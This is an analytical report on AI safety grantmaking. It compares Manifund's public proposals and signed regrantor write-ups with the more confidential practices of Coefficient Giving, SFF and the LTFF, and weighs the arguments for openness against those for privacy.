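# Manifund's public grant proposals and published regrantor reasoning in AI safety funding

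## What Manifund publishes and what other AI safety funders publish

Manifund is a small American charity that runs a website where people raise money for charitable projects. Most of the money goes to AI safety, the research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. People post funding requests on the site, donors and grantmakers decide there whether to fund them, and anyone can read who asked, for how much, who gave and why. Most AI safety money instead comes from bigger funders that take applications in confidence, have staff or advisers decide on them, and afterwards publish a list of the grants they made, describing each in anything from a few words to a paragraph.

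A *public proposal* is a funding application that anyone can read and comment on as soon as its author posts it, even if no one funds it. A *closed funder* keeps applications confidential and publishes at most the grants it makes, with or without reasons.

### Where Manifund came from

Austin Chen, formerly of the prediction-market site Manifold Markets, founded Manifund in 2023 and still runs it. About two people work there full time, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds AI safety. Manifund's legal name is Manifold for Charity, and it describes itself as a 501(c)(3) public charity, a US tax status that lets donors deduct their gifts.

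The site started as an experiment with impact certificates, which are shares in a charitable project that pay out if a funder later awards the project a prize. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wanted to try them out, and Chen and one colleague built the first version of the site for that trial in two weeks, according to Manifund's review of 2023.

*Regranting* came a few months later. In regranting, a donor gives a budget to chosen individuals, called *regrantors*, who each decide alone which projects to fund. In AI safety, they are usually researchers or organisers with another job. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, pioneered the method in 2022 and gave away roughly $100m in six months, according to the announcement of Manifund's own regranting programme. The Future Fund ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Grant applicants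 across effective altruism, the movement that most AI safety funders grew out of, then waited much longer for an answer. Manifund's founders had also waited, and they had reason to think well of regrantors because an offer from one at the Future Fund had started Manifold's first investment round.

In May 2023 Manifund met an anonymous donor, "D", who wanted to spend $1.5m the way the Future Fund had. D chose five well-credentialed regrantors and gave them budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Manifund added eleven more people with budgets of around $50,000 each, some of whom had little or no record as grantmakers. Most of the money for these eleven came from a grant Manifund had received from another funder.

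Manifund chose to publish its grant information. It listed "All grant information is public" among the ways its programme differed from the Future Fund's, and gave as its reasons public feedback, accountability and the chance for regrantors to build a track record. A commenter on the announcement thought that some details, such as those of a grant for medical expenses, should eventually be visible only to donors. Chen replied that in an ideal world almost nothing would be private, with a possible exception for things like bomb construction. He also thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that Manifund would change course within a year. The policy was still in place in late 2026, when Manifund described its proposals, evaluations, finances, source code and meeting notes as public.

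### One grant from start to finish

In February 2026, five regrantors gave $365,000 to Forethought, a research group that studies how to manage the transition to superintelligent AI. The process began privately, according to the explanation by Neel Nanda, the regrantor who gave the most, which opens with "I asked Forethought to apply". His explanation is public in *Where regrantors give*, Manifund's dashboard of every regrant. Manifund had expected most regrants to start with a conversation between regrantor and recipient, and to take less than two weeks from there. Applicants without an introduction can instead post a public proposal, which regrantors or ordinary donors may choose to fund. Manifund reported that this open call drew 150 projects in 2023, and that about forty individual donors gave $95,000 to them.

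Either way, the project gets a page with the recipient's name, a description of the work and the amount. A regrantor who funds it offers an amount and adds a *write-up*, the grantmaker's published explanation for the grant (some are one sentence long). Other regrantors can fund the same project. Besides Nanda's $200,000, Manifund's dashboard lists $100,000 for Forethought from Ethan Perez, $50,000 from Alexandra Bates, and smaller sums from two others. Perez wrote that Forethought's work had raised several new areas of research for him and his collaborators. Members of the public can comment on the page, question the applicant or donate.

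Before paying out a grant that a regrantor has offered, Manifund's staff check that it is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission. As a 501(c)(3), Manifund cannot fund political campaigns. It reserves the right to veto any grant for any reason, but it commits to deferring strongly to the regrantor's judgement. Regrantors may fund their own projects, though staff review those grants more closely. In the last weeks of 2023, regrantors offered more money than the pool held, so Manifund turned down two recommendations that it would have approved at another time. Once a grant is approved, Manifund sends the money to the recipient's account on its site, where the recipient can withdraw it.

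The public learns more about what happens after some grants than after others. In 2023, the regrantor Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 for computing costs on alignment projects that Perez was mentoring. Two months later, after seeing the progress, he gave another $200,000 and explained why in a comment. Joel Becker, who gave $150,000 to the Sydney research group Lyptus in April 2026, posted an updated assessment of its leader and noted that his original comment about the leader was still accurate. The independent researcher Joseph Bloom sent monthly reports to Marcus Abramovitch, the regrantor who had funded him, but readers of Manifund's annual review learned only that he "seems to have" made good progress.

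Manifund's site does not show the conversation that led Nanda to invite Forethought, or the name of D, whose money launched the programme. It also doesn't show refusals, because a regrantor who reads a proposal and decides not to fund it has no need to record that. An outsider therefore can't tell whether several regrantors turned down an unfunded proposal or none of them opened it. If someone approaches a regrantor privately and is turned down, there may be no page at all. Manifund also advises people whose grants are unsuitable for publication to go to other funders, so the public record is complete only for grants that both sides were willing to make public.

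### How much money is involved

Manifund sent $2.06m to 88 projects in 2023 through grants and impact certificates, including $1.57m for technical AI safety, according to its review. By the middle of 2026, its 22 regrantors had made 331 regrants worth $5.1m, an average of about $15,000 each, according to its dashboard. Individual grants between April 2025 and June 2026 ranged from $50 to $200,000.

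The totals for the whole platform are larger than the regranting figures and easy to confuse with them. Donors of every kind gave $7.05m through the site between 1 January and 1 November 2026, according to Manifund's bulletin. By late November the all-time total was about $18m, of which $5.64m had passed through regrantors, according to Manifund. More than two-thirds of the total therefore came from other sources. Some of it comes from funders that take no open applications. One is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund built to move fast, which made 28 grants worth $2.77m through its Manifund account in the first ten months of 2026.

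Manifund's practices apply to a very small share of the money in AI safety. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder in the field. According to Manifund's bulletin, Coefficient's public lists for 2025 contain 232 grants worth about $409m, an average of around $1.8m each. That total is nearly seventy times the $5.9m for all of Manifund in the same year. It is probably an undercount, since the lists omit some large grants, including one of $160m that Coefficient announced in July 2026.

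### What the closed funders show

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, grew out of a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) presented the new name as part of an effort to advise more donors besides Tuna and Moskovitz. The funder's staff explain their reasons for grants in internal write-ups that it does not publish. In the five-stage process that Coefficient Giving has outlined, an investigator who wants to make a grant sends senior staff a short one at the outset and a more detailed one before approval.

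Outsiders received a separate text. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* describes a procedure in which the communications team drafted a description of the grant and the reasons for it, the investigator approved the wording, and the grantee sometimes saw it before publication. From 2023, most pages about grants to individuals left out the recipient's name. The funder produced such pages for most grants from 2012 to mid-2025, then stopped. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the vast majority of grants now appear in a database, typically within a few months, except where publicity could endanger a grantee or undermine the work.

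Open Philanthropy's old grant pages were already short. In *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants*, Vasco Grilo (2024) looked up the largest grant in each of Open Philanthropy's 30 focus areas as of 17 February 2024. The grants averaged $14.2m and their explanations two and a half paragraphs, though 23 of the 30 explanations were a single paragraph. Grilo wrote that Manifund's write-ups were a few paragraphs long, while the Effective Altruism Funds wrote one sentence for the vast majority of grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund wrote a few words.

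I would not lean on these numbers too heavily.

The sample covers every cause from malaria to farm animals, and the entry for Manifund is based on an impression, not a word count. Linch, who then worked at EA Funds, objected in a comment on the post that word count is a poor measure of how much useful information a funder shares. The ranking is also dated, because Coefficient has since discontinued the summary pages that Grilo measured.

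The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, publishes many figures but very little explanation. It accepts application forms on a rolling basis. Panels of outside evaluators then state how much value they see in each additional dollar for each applicant, and an algorithm turns their answers into recommended amounts. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists each organisation's total, a breakdown by panel and a purpose, which is almost always "General support". Of the $1.6m for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old AI safety group in Berkeley, one panel accounted for $1,561,000 and the main panel for $46,000. The announcement does not explain the gap, and three of the twelve evaluators chose to remain anonymous.

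Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what organisations would have received if SFF had had another $5m or $15m to spend. It was an attempt to steer other donors towards them, again without reasons. Because the method could pick out new recipients as well as larger sums for old ones, the list came close to naming near misses. SFF also shows that regranting doesn't have to come with publicity. According to Manifund's bulletin, around forty people hold SFF budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they approve quick "Speculation Grants". This is effectively regranting, but the 2025 list gives the amounts of these grants without naming the people who approved them.

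The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017, and what it disclosed changed a lot over time. In 2019 its managers published long explanations of individual grants. One manager, Oliver Habryka, later called his own explanations "quite rough" in a reply to Grilo. In the same discussion, Linch recalled that detailed reasoning for every grant had been feasible when a cycle had 27 grants. Even in those years the fund did not name rejected applicants, though it offered them public feedback if they asked.

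The LTFF later made about 200 grants a year. Its parent, EA Funds, set up a public database listing each grant's recipient, amount and a short project summary, to save managers the time they had spent writing reasoned reports. The fund continued to publish reports for a time, and the last one covered May 2023 to March 2024. It was 13,000 words long and covered 327 grantees, but by Grilo's reading only 15 grants got a few paragraphs and the rest got a sentence each. The database includes only 700 of the more than 820 grants the LTFF made, and Manifund's bulletin estimates that the missing grants total about $4.9m.

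EA Funds closed the LTFF in August 2026. According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the managers wanted to do other work, and some of the grants they cared about most were legally awkward for the parent charity. They retired the name because they thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should build its own record.

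That team, led by Lowe Lundin, runs the Transformative AI Fund, which typically makes early-stage grants of $10,000 to $150,000 (EA Funds, *Transformative AI Fund*). EA Funds announced it as "Transparent by default". The fund will list its public grants in the database and issue quarterly reports with breakdowns by cause and size and a sample of write-ups. The first report is due before the end of 2026. Grants too sensitive to list will still count in the totals. The fund had published no grants or reports by 1 November 2026, according to Manifund's bulletin. The database had no third-quarter entries for any of EA Funds' other funds either.

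| Funder | Applications | Rejected applications | List of grants | Length of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | Public once posted | Unfunded proposals visible, private refusals not | All grants | One sentence to several paragraphs |
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Confidential | Not visible | Vast majority | Often one paragraph until mid-2025, now a database entry |
| LTFF (closed August 2026) | Confidential | Not visible | Most | Long in 2019, later one sentence for most grants |
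| SFF | Confidential | Not visible, apart from possible near misses in 2025 | Most | A few words |

Funders sometimes share confidential applications with other funders and evaluators, but not with the public. When the LTFF closed, EA Funds passed almost all of its applications, with the applicants' consent, to Lightcone Commons. Habryka had announced this platform the month before, and several funders and evaluators use it to consider a shared pool of requests. Manifund's bulletin reports fifteen evaluators on the platform and lists six funders for the first round. The platform also imports Manifund proposals, which were already public.

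## The case for publishing proposals and reasons

Manifund's supporters argue that regrantors choose more carefully when donors can judge them, and that working in public lets grantees show other funders who backed them, strangers find projects they would otherwise never have heard of, and everyone learn from past decisions. These reasons call for different amounts of openness. A funder could publish only a list of its grants, add the grantmakers' reasons, or open the applications as well.

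### Accountability

Signed grants give each regrantor a personal record, which Manifund has used to allocate money. In the summer of 2023, it raised the budgets of two regrantors, Marcus Abramovitch and Evan Hubinger, by $50,000 each for the grants they had found so far, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*. In an appeal to donors, Manifund (2026) proposed starting budgets of $200,000 for fifteen proven regrantors and $50,000 for twenty others.

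Joel Becker, who had one of the smaller regranting budgets in 2023, made eight grants that year, worth about $51,000. He had donated to charity before, but weighing up projects had been closer to a hobby. Regranting, he wrote, "forced me to interrogate my process". He attributed this partly to the larger sums but mostly to social pressure: he felt responsible for whether a project happened, he did not want to look dumb in front of his professional peers, and he had to choose among projects that nobody had approved for him. He came to think his earlier giving had been in some sense corrupted, and planned to stop his recurring donations.

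Of the pressures Becker described, only the fear of looking dumb in public depends on publicity. A regrantor who worked in private would still feel responsible and face projects without a stamp of approval. Becker did not say how much each pressure mattered, so his account is better evidence for letting one person decide than for publishing the decision.

He did use the open site deliberately. He promised on his profile to post questions and evaluations in public and to invite criticism of his thinking, and he left critical comments on several proposals. He meant some of his small grants to signal interest, not endorsement. Other regrantors commented on four of the projects he funded and agreed with his reasoning or deferred to it, which could be herding as easily as scrutiny.

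It is less clear whether donors read these records. Becker saw only one person, Cullen O'Keefe, add money to regrantors' budgets, and most of it went to Becker. Manifund also found that individual donors gave far less to regrantors than directly to projects. The large donor D did review the programme in September 2023 and thought the grants were somewhat better than expected, but a donor of that size could have asked for a private report.

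Accountability requires a funder to publish each grant with the grantmaker's name and, preferably, reasons written before the project's outcome is known. Without the reasons, a reader can't tell good judgement from luck. Public applications add only a partial check on what regrantors passed over.

### Social proof

A new organisation has no track record, so funders look at who else has funded it. Manifund (2025) told prospective donors that public write-ups give grantees social proof, which helps them raise money and hire. Its main example is Timaeus, a research group that started with a Manifund grant.

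In the summer of 2023, Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues asked for six months of funding on Manifund to test a research idea called developmental interpretability. They suspected that neural networks acquire much of their inner structure in abrupt shifts during training, and that studying those shifts could help researchers understand what a network has learned. Their proposal listed no other funding, only pending requests to two other funders, SFF and Lightspeed. They acknowledged that the work might accelerate AI capabilities but declined to explain publicly how.

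Hoogland applied through the open call but already knew the main funder. Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had mentored Hoogland in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and knew the work of others on the team. He gave $100,000 and wrote that he believed the team "quite capable of tackling this problem". Contributions from Abramovitch, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, and Rachel Weinberg, who worked at Manifund, brought the total to $143,200.

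According to Manifund's newsletter at the time, Weinberg offered a 10% match and Hubinger took her up on it. Manifund later simplified the order of events slightly, saying that Weinberg and Kidd added money because of Hubinger's funding and endorsement.

Timaeus announced itself that October and listed Hubinger as an adviser. SFF gave it $455,000 later that autumn. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) quoted Hoogland as "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support had played a significant role in getting money from SFF and others, because funders could see who backed the work and why. Richardson, who had just joined Manifund's staff, thought Timaeus would probably have got the money anyway. Timaeus had already applied to SFF when the proposal went up. It is also unclear from Hoogland's recollection how much of any effect came from Hubinger's public comment and how much from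 having Hubinger's support at all, which Timaeus could have mentioned in any confidential application.

Public backing also did not guarantee funding on Manifund itself. Timaeus later asked for $670,000 there and received $80,680, about 12%, according to Manifund's *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026). Coefficient Giving, SFF and the UK's AI Security Institute helped keep the group running.

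In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that received $160m from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calculated what the regrantors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 from all sources in 2023. Manifund credited it with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32m, and assumed that a charity sells the same fraction of itself to its donors each year. Under that assumption, Timaeus's value grew in proportion to the money it raised, by a factor of about 53 ($32m/$599,700). Manifund's $143,000 would have become $7.6m, more than the $5.2m it had put into regranting since the programme began.

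The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Four of the seven founders whom Resolution named came from Timaeus, so 20% may be too low. Crediting Timaeus with half of the grant gives a multiple of 133 and a stake of $19m. But only $108m of the grant is firm, and the remaining $52m depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. If Timaeus is credited with 20% of the firm part alone, the multiple falls to 36 and the stake to just under $5.2m, which roughly equals the whole regranting budget instead of exceeding it. Manifund also left out dilution. Each time a startup sells new shares, its early investors own a smaller part of it. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself every year, three later rounds would have cut the original multiple to about 27.

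Even the lowest of these figures would be an excellent return, but none of them measures the effect of publishing proposals and reasons. SFF gave $455,000 in the same year, so by the same arithmetic its money also grew 53-fold, to about $24m, even though SFF publishes only a few words about each grant. Any donor who gives early to an organisation that later raises a lot of money gets a high return by this calculation. Hubinger could give early because he had mentored the founder. The lesson Manifund itself drew was to give early and to follow people who have done so successfully.

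Manifund publishes much more than a grantee needs for social proof. A plain list naming who gave and how much is enough, and the application can stay private. Published reasons help most when the reader knows neither the field nor the regrantor.

### Discovery

Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a game in which players tried to explain what individual neurons in a small language model responded to. Its developer, Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who was fairly new to AI, posted the project on Manifund with a working demo, and Chen gave $2,500 from his own regranting budget. In a write-up still on the project's Manifund page, now titled *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen praised the design and Lin's record of shipping apps. He had little idea whether the game would help AI safety and asked the technical regrantors to weigh in.

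Other people asked questions on the page. Anton Makiievskyi, a donor, asked why the network couldn't write the explanations itself. Lin replied that GPT-4 had already written some and they weren't great. After Lin won a $25,000 grant elsewhere, Becker asked how it changed the request, and Lin said to reduce the request by that amount.

Lin later dropped the game and, with the researcher Joseph Bloom, turned Neuronpedia into a tool for studying how language models work internally. DeepMind and Anthropic have used it, according to Manifund. Chen now calls the grant one of his most prescient. His original reasons show that he was right about the developer more than the idea.

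Neuronpedia still ran short of money after the $2,500. Lin wrote in a forum post that a three-month grant was about to run out and that personal savings were paying some of the bills. By February 2024 all the grant money was gone, and Lin was seeking $250,000 on Manifund for a year's work. The project was then funded by the LTFF, a closed funder to which Lin had applied in the ordinary way.

The funding of a small survey of AI safety research shows more directly how a public proposal can reach a larger funder. Gavin Leech asked for $8,000 to $17,000 to update the survey in 2024, and Neel Nanda and Kidd quickly gave $9,000. According to Richardson, Matt Putz then heard of the proposal through a forum post by Manifund, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000. Other donors gave $12,000, so Manifund overstated Coefficient Giving's share when it later wrote that the forum post led Coefficient Giving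 to "fund the rest".

MATS and Lantern Bioworks are weaker examples. Kidd told Manifund that someone had contacted MATS about funding it after seeing its Manifund page, but Manifund did not report whether this led to any funding. MATS was already fairly well known, and $150,000 of the $190,000 it raised on the site came from one regrantor, Tristan Hume of Anthropic, who had visited the programme.

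Lantern Bioworks, a startup that wanted to prevent tooth decay with a modified mouth bacterium, drew far more attention. A friend of Manifund's posted its proposal on Hacker News, a technology forum, where it reached first place with 260 upvotes and 171 comments. In Manifund's first weekly newsletter, Chen took this and the arrival of seven new donors as a sign that posting proposals in public was working. Yet $40,000 of the $40,600 that Lantern raised on Manifund was an investment from the budgets of two regrantors, one of them Chen, and eight other donors put in the remaining $600 or so.

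Strangers gave more to other projects. In 2023, about forty individuals gave a total of $95,000 to open-call projects, and Manifund had no earlier relationship with many of them. Dylan Mavrides gave $25,000 to Bloom's research, which brought it to its minimum funding goal. By August, independent donors had given $6,000 to a theoretical project called "Alignment is Hard" without a regrantor's help. Still, the ten biggest individual donors on the site gave between $4,000 and $25,000 each that year, so the money came more from a few large donors than from many small ones.

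Donors who find a project this way depend on how someone describes it. The newsletter that celebrated Lantern also praised the "stellar track record" of Holly Elmore, who wanted to organise a campaign for a moratorium on frontier AI. One commenter called this hagiography and objected to a one-sided appeal for money. Another said that descriptions written mainly as hype made them less likely to fund a project. Elmore partly agreed with the criticism of her record, but Chen stood by his summary.

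The open call also takes staff time, because Manifund has to screen a steady flow of proposals, many of them poor fits. Manifund has found that regrantors generally prefer projects they initiate themselves, though Chen put half his budget into the open call.

Of the four arguments, only discovery requires public applications, because a list of past grants can't lead anyone to a project that is still looking for money. Even then, publishing applications on the open web mainly helps projects reach strangers, since funders can also find projects through a confidential shared pool such as Lightcone Commons.

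### Shared learning

Manifund wrote in its review of 2023 that how funders decide is "something of a mystery" to most people in effective altruism. Publishing the reasons for a grant can clear up some of that mystery. On Manifund's site, Hubinger's explanation of a grant to an independent alignment researcher has separate headings for his reservations, how he chose the amount, and conflicts of interest. He warned that independent work without a mentor did not have a fantastic track record. He would have funded the full request, but his budget was running low, so he gave less and asked other funders to top up the grant. Someone planning a similar application can learn from this what to address, and other funders can learn that he gave less because of his budget rather than doubts about the grant.

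Kidd also reposted his reasons for a $25,000 grant to PIBBSS on a public forum, under the title *Why I funded PIBBSS*. He thinks PIBBSS mainly supports basic research that may well produce nothing useful but could be critical if AI safety turns out to be very hard. About half the technical research at MATS was basic and half was applied.

Applicants can also reply. Brian Wang, who was seeking funding for antiviral work, called a public exchange with Becker "a breath of fresh air". Such exchanges depend on people making time for them, and discussion among the regrantors tapered off after the first couple of months.

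Other funders and outside critics can learn from a list of recipients and amounts, even without proposals or reasons. Becker noticed that more than 30% of Manifund's money in 2023 had gone to MATS, the LTFF and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He doubted that any of them especially needed regranting. Anyone with the list could have made that criticism and used the same figures to look for neglected work.

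Public proposals and reasoning help outsiders judge past grants. In a review for Manifund, Richardson picked three regrants as favourites, including Timaeus and Leech's survey, and three as poor fits for the programme. Richardson described the judgements as low-confidence, and Chen added that the three poor fits were not necessarily bad grants. One of the poor fits was Adam Gleave's $100,000 grant to SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. Richardson didn't know the team personally but worried that its leaders were inexperienced given how fast it was growing. Gleave had raised the same concern in his comments, as had SaferAI in its proposal, so a reviewer with no inside knowledge could find it and weigh it against Gleave's case for the grant. Gleave still backed SaferAI because, he argued, few policy groups in the EU had gained any traction and this one could not take Open Philanthropy's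 money.

Richardson could learn much less about a $200,000 grant from Leopold Aschenbrenner to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The grant was for a new test of AI models, and the proposal disclosed very little because of confidentiality. Richardson feared the test might help companies build more capable models, but could not tell from the page who would own it or how they would use it.

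The remaining poor fit was $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Richardson thought a donor who valued the centre's work could give to it directly. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only a couple of weeks old and suggested instead judging his earlier grant for WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models. Manifund printed the objection and a year later included WMDP among its best regrants. Manifund was still assessing its own programme, and it published the review while raising money for the next round. But because the grants and most of the reasons are public, a sceptic can repeat the review with a different selection of grants.

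Readers can check a proposal against its results only if the results are public too. In August 2026, Timaeus posted its final report on the second Manifund grant, which covered the four projects it had proposed. It had not built the promised detector for hidden behaviours in AI models, had never started the project on jailbreaks, and had turned some of the other work into papers. The Manifund page now shows both the original plan and that outcome. A funder that keeps its applications private could still publish similar reports.

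## The case for deciding in private

Defenders of confidential grantmaking worry first about applicants who need help with medical bills or have never had a grant before. These applicants have more to lose from a permanent public page than an established research group like Timaeus, which can publish a list of projects it never finished and still raise money. Defenders also argue that grantmakers speak more frankly in private, that publicity exposes them to personal attacks, and that a public write-up is a poor record of why they made a grant.

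### Exposure of applicants

When a commenter on Manifund's 2023 announcement questioned whether everyone should see a grant for medical expenses, Chen admitted that his preference for openness was probably "idiosyncratic". He believed openness had been very good for Manifold, his prediction-market company, and was copying the approach at Manifund.

Another commenter pointed out that the harm depends on the applicant's name. An employer who searches for John Smith may never find the grant page, but will find it straight away if the name is nearly unique. People with rare names therefore have more reason not to apply, however good their projects are. The commenter suggested making it harder to find the pages through a search for the grantee's name. That would help with most employers, but less within AI safety, where several regrantors run teams or training programmes that an applicant may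 later want to join.

Manifund kept the policy despite Chen's 30% estimate, and wrote in its review of 2023 that taking and screening applications in public "went very well". But it could judge only from the people who had applied, because anyone put off by the public page never appeared on the site.

Several people told EA Funds that they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. The manager who explained this found it understandable, since an applicant might worry about future jobs or be asking for money for mental health support. EA Funds then let applicants opt out of public reports. It promised individuals and new organisations that opting out would very rarely affect their chances, but said it might slightly reduce an established organisation's chances.

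Donors objected. One doubted that paying for personal mental health support was a good way to improve the long-term future, and said that hiding such grants would also hide a reason not to give to the fund. This donor suggested that, as a compromise, EA Funds publish the total spent on such support each quarter without naming anyone. The manager liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even broad categories. A later head of EA Funds replied that the funds were mostly for donors who were happy to rely on the managers' judgement. Another commenter thought this conflicted with how others promoted the funds, since the charity Giving What We Can recommended them to "most people", who could not assess the managers.

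Notes that Manifund published from a meeting with EA Funds record 32 private grants out of roughly 300 in a year, or about one in nine. Compulsory publicity would probably drive away a smaller share, since some of those grantees would presumably have accepted a public page if they had no choice. Those driven away could still include some of the people who most need the money.

Open Philanthropy published almost all its grants but made exceptions to avoid harming three groups of grantees. Some lived in countries whose governments had targeted people who run charitable projects. Others worked on contentious political issues, where publicity could help their opponents prepare. A third group asked for privacy. When Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual grantees in 2023, it also removed names from some older pages.

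The funder still published the amounts and focus areas, so outsiders could see how much it gave to individuals in a field but could no longer look up what a particular person had received. This protects applicants while leaving the funder open to some scrutiny. It also prevents an important check, because readers who don't know who received a grant can't tell whether the money went to a friend of the grantmaker.

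### Candour

Linch, who evaluated grants for the LTFF before it closed, has explained why the fund did not usually publish its reasons for rejecting applicants. An assessment might rest on information given in confidence. Writing up the reasons took time, and a funder that criticised someone it had just turned down could look as if it were "punching down". The managers' judgements were also highly subjective, and Linch feared that other funders would follow a published rejection instead of forming their own view. Promising people might also not apply if they risked public criticism.

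The anonymised cases that Linch described strengthen the argument. In one, a colleague passed on rumours about an applicant, and Linch's own inquiries raised enough concern about the person's integrity to rule out a grant. In another, Linch had milder worries about an applicant's history and was looking into them when a different funder paid for the project. As far as Linch could later tell, none of those worries came true. If the LTFF had published them, the applicant might still be answering questions about them.

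One commenter replied that most of these reasons count equally against telling other funders in private, which Linch favoured. A bad impression shared privately can also cause herding, and the applicant never gets to answer it. The commenter thought funders should publish serious findings, such as faked data, and keep most weaker impressions to themselves. I find this persuasive as an objection to whisper networks, but it does little to help a funder whose source asked not to be quoted.

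A more ordinary obstacle to explaining decisions is time. *Grantmakers should give more feedback*, an essay by the founder of EA Romania, quotes Linch's view that detailed feedback to rejected applicants is rarely worthwhile. Changing someone's plans for the better takes careful attention and several conversations, and applicants may overreact to a quick remark because it comes from a funder. According to rough figures in the essay's comments, the LTFF received about 911 applications in 2023 and funded 196. Spending an hour on an explanation for each of the other 715 would have taken one person about 18 full working weeks.

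The essay's author thought that silence was disrespectful to people who had spent time on an application, and that a funder could at least write more than one sentence. A commenter had seen an easy solution at SFF, which told rejected applicants when they were not in the top few per cent of rejections. The commenter dropped the project as a result and thought that was the right decision. SFF could give this feedback without publishing anything.

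Manifund's regrantors don't have to record their refusals either, so Linch's argument applies less to Manifund than it first seems to. Leaving a refusal unrecorded saves the regrantor time and spares the applicant written criticism, although visitors may still take the lack of funding as a negative judgment.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, turned against near-total openness after years of trying it. In 2007 he had accused large foundations of "mind-blowing arrogance" for keeping their data and reasoning confidential. He expected useful ideas to come from anywhere, so he thought funders should show their thinking to as many people as possible. But by *Some thoughts on public discourse* (2017), he could hardly think of a case in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised something new and changed the funder's mind. The valuable criticism came from a few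 well-informed people, most of whom already had a relationship with the organisation. Careless public writing could damage those relationships and give hostile readers something to quote in bad faith.

Explaining funding decisions publicly also took a lot of work. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) reported spending more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why the risks of advanced AI deserved funding. Other staff spent additional time on them, and the posts still gave only a broad outline of the reasoning. By then, Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant.

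Karnofsky acknowledged a less flattering explanation, that he had wanted openness as an outsider and needed it less once he could get information privately. He thought this was part of the reason but not the main part. He continued to write in public because it clarified his thinking and because he wondered how newcomers would become well-informed critics if all the serious conversations happened offline.

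Readers replied that Karnofsky had mostly considered how publishing helped or hurt Open Philanthropy itself. One said that its published research had saved them months of work. This seems to me the best answer to him, because if most of the benefit goes to other people, a funder that publishes only when it learns something in return will publish too little. His experience is also an imperfect guide to Manifund, where the people commenting on a small project are often other regrantors who know the subject. They are much closer to the informed critics he valued than to the general public.

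### Pressure on grantmakers

The first regrantors Manifund announced included Chen and Rachel Weinberg, who ran the site together and had recently married. Each had a budget of $50,000. An anonymous commenter objected that Weinberg had no record as a grantmaker, suggested that the founders were giving privileges to friends, and asked whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. The comment also included personal details that had little to do with how Manifund had set the budget.

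Chen replied that he had hired Weinberg to build the site after consulting Scott Alexander and the charity's board of advisers, and that he and Weinberg had taken budgets so that they would use their own product. Weinberg wrote that the idea had made her uncomfortable and that she had at first told Chen no. She agreed that it looked bad but thought it had been a good decision because making grants had led her to improve the site, including the questions that prompt regrantors for their reasons.

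Another reader argued that $10,000 would have been enough to test a website with grants a fifth of the size. Chen replied that this would pay someone for a month or two, which amounts to a single regrant. Another asked whether donors knew that the people building the platform also saw themselves as grantmakers. Chen replied that they had told the main donor in advance that they were choosing themselves as grantmakers.

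Accountability is supposed to produce answers like these. At a closed funder, perhaps only the board and the main donor would have known all of this. But it's not clear that the thread changed any decision. Chen defended the size of the budget and said only that Weinberg might pass some of the remainder to another regrantor.

The thread also did personal harm. One reader wrote that the average person would have found the original comment "incredibly hurtful and off-putting". Another, Elizabeth, rewrote the challenge in three sentences that asked how Manifund had chosen its regrantors and raised the conflict of interest without accusing anyone of corruption. Elizabeth was not fully satisfied with Chen's answer but thought the anonymous donor was the person with standing to object. Elizabeth's version would probably have brought out the same facts, but a funder that takes comments from everyone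 can't count on getting a comment like that first.

The exposure was also very uneven: anyone could look up the regrantor, while the critic and the donor both remained anonymous.

Larger funders have other reasons to worry. Karnofsky listed harassment by opponents among the risks of sharing too much, and noted that people who fund work on AI risk can seem alarmist to some observers and obsessed with technology to others. It is hard to say how much such pressure deters people from regranting. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Joel Becker recalled expecting people to treat him differently once he had money to give. This happened only a little, and he felt able to control it. But he had volunteered for the job and invited criticism, so his experience is a poor guide to how people who turned it down would have felt.

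### Writing for an audience

Grantees can read what a regrantor writes about them on Manifund. A regrantor who wants to stay on good terms with a grantee, or help them raise more money, has a reason to praise the work and leave out doubts. A regrantor who expects criticism may also prefer projects that are easy to defend in a paragraph. Manifund's critics don't seem to have made this charge, so it is best treated as an argument about incentives, supported by indirect evidence.

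Some of that evidence is on Manifund's dashboard, which lists 25 contributions by regrantors to the eight largest projects in Manifund's 2025 grantmaking cycle and includes an excerpt of the reasons for 19 of them. All 19 excerpts are favourable, and a few address the grantee directly. Ethan Perez, for example, told Forethought to "Keep up the amazing work!" The closest to a reservation is Marius Hobbhahn's note that Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, was not the kind of project he had meant to fund.

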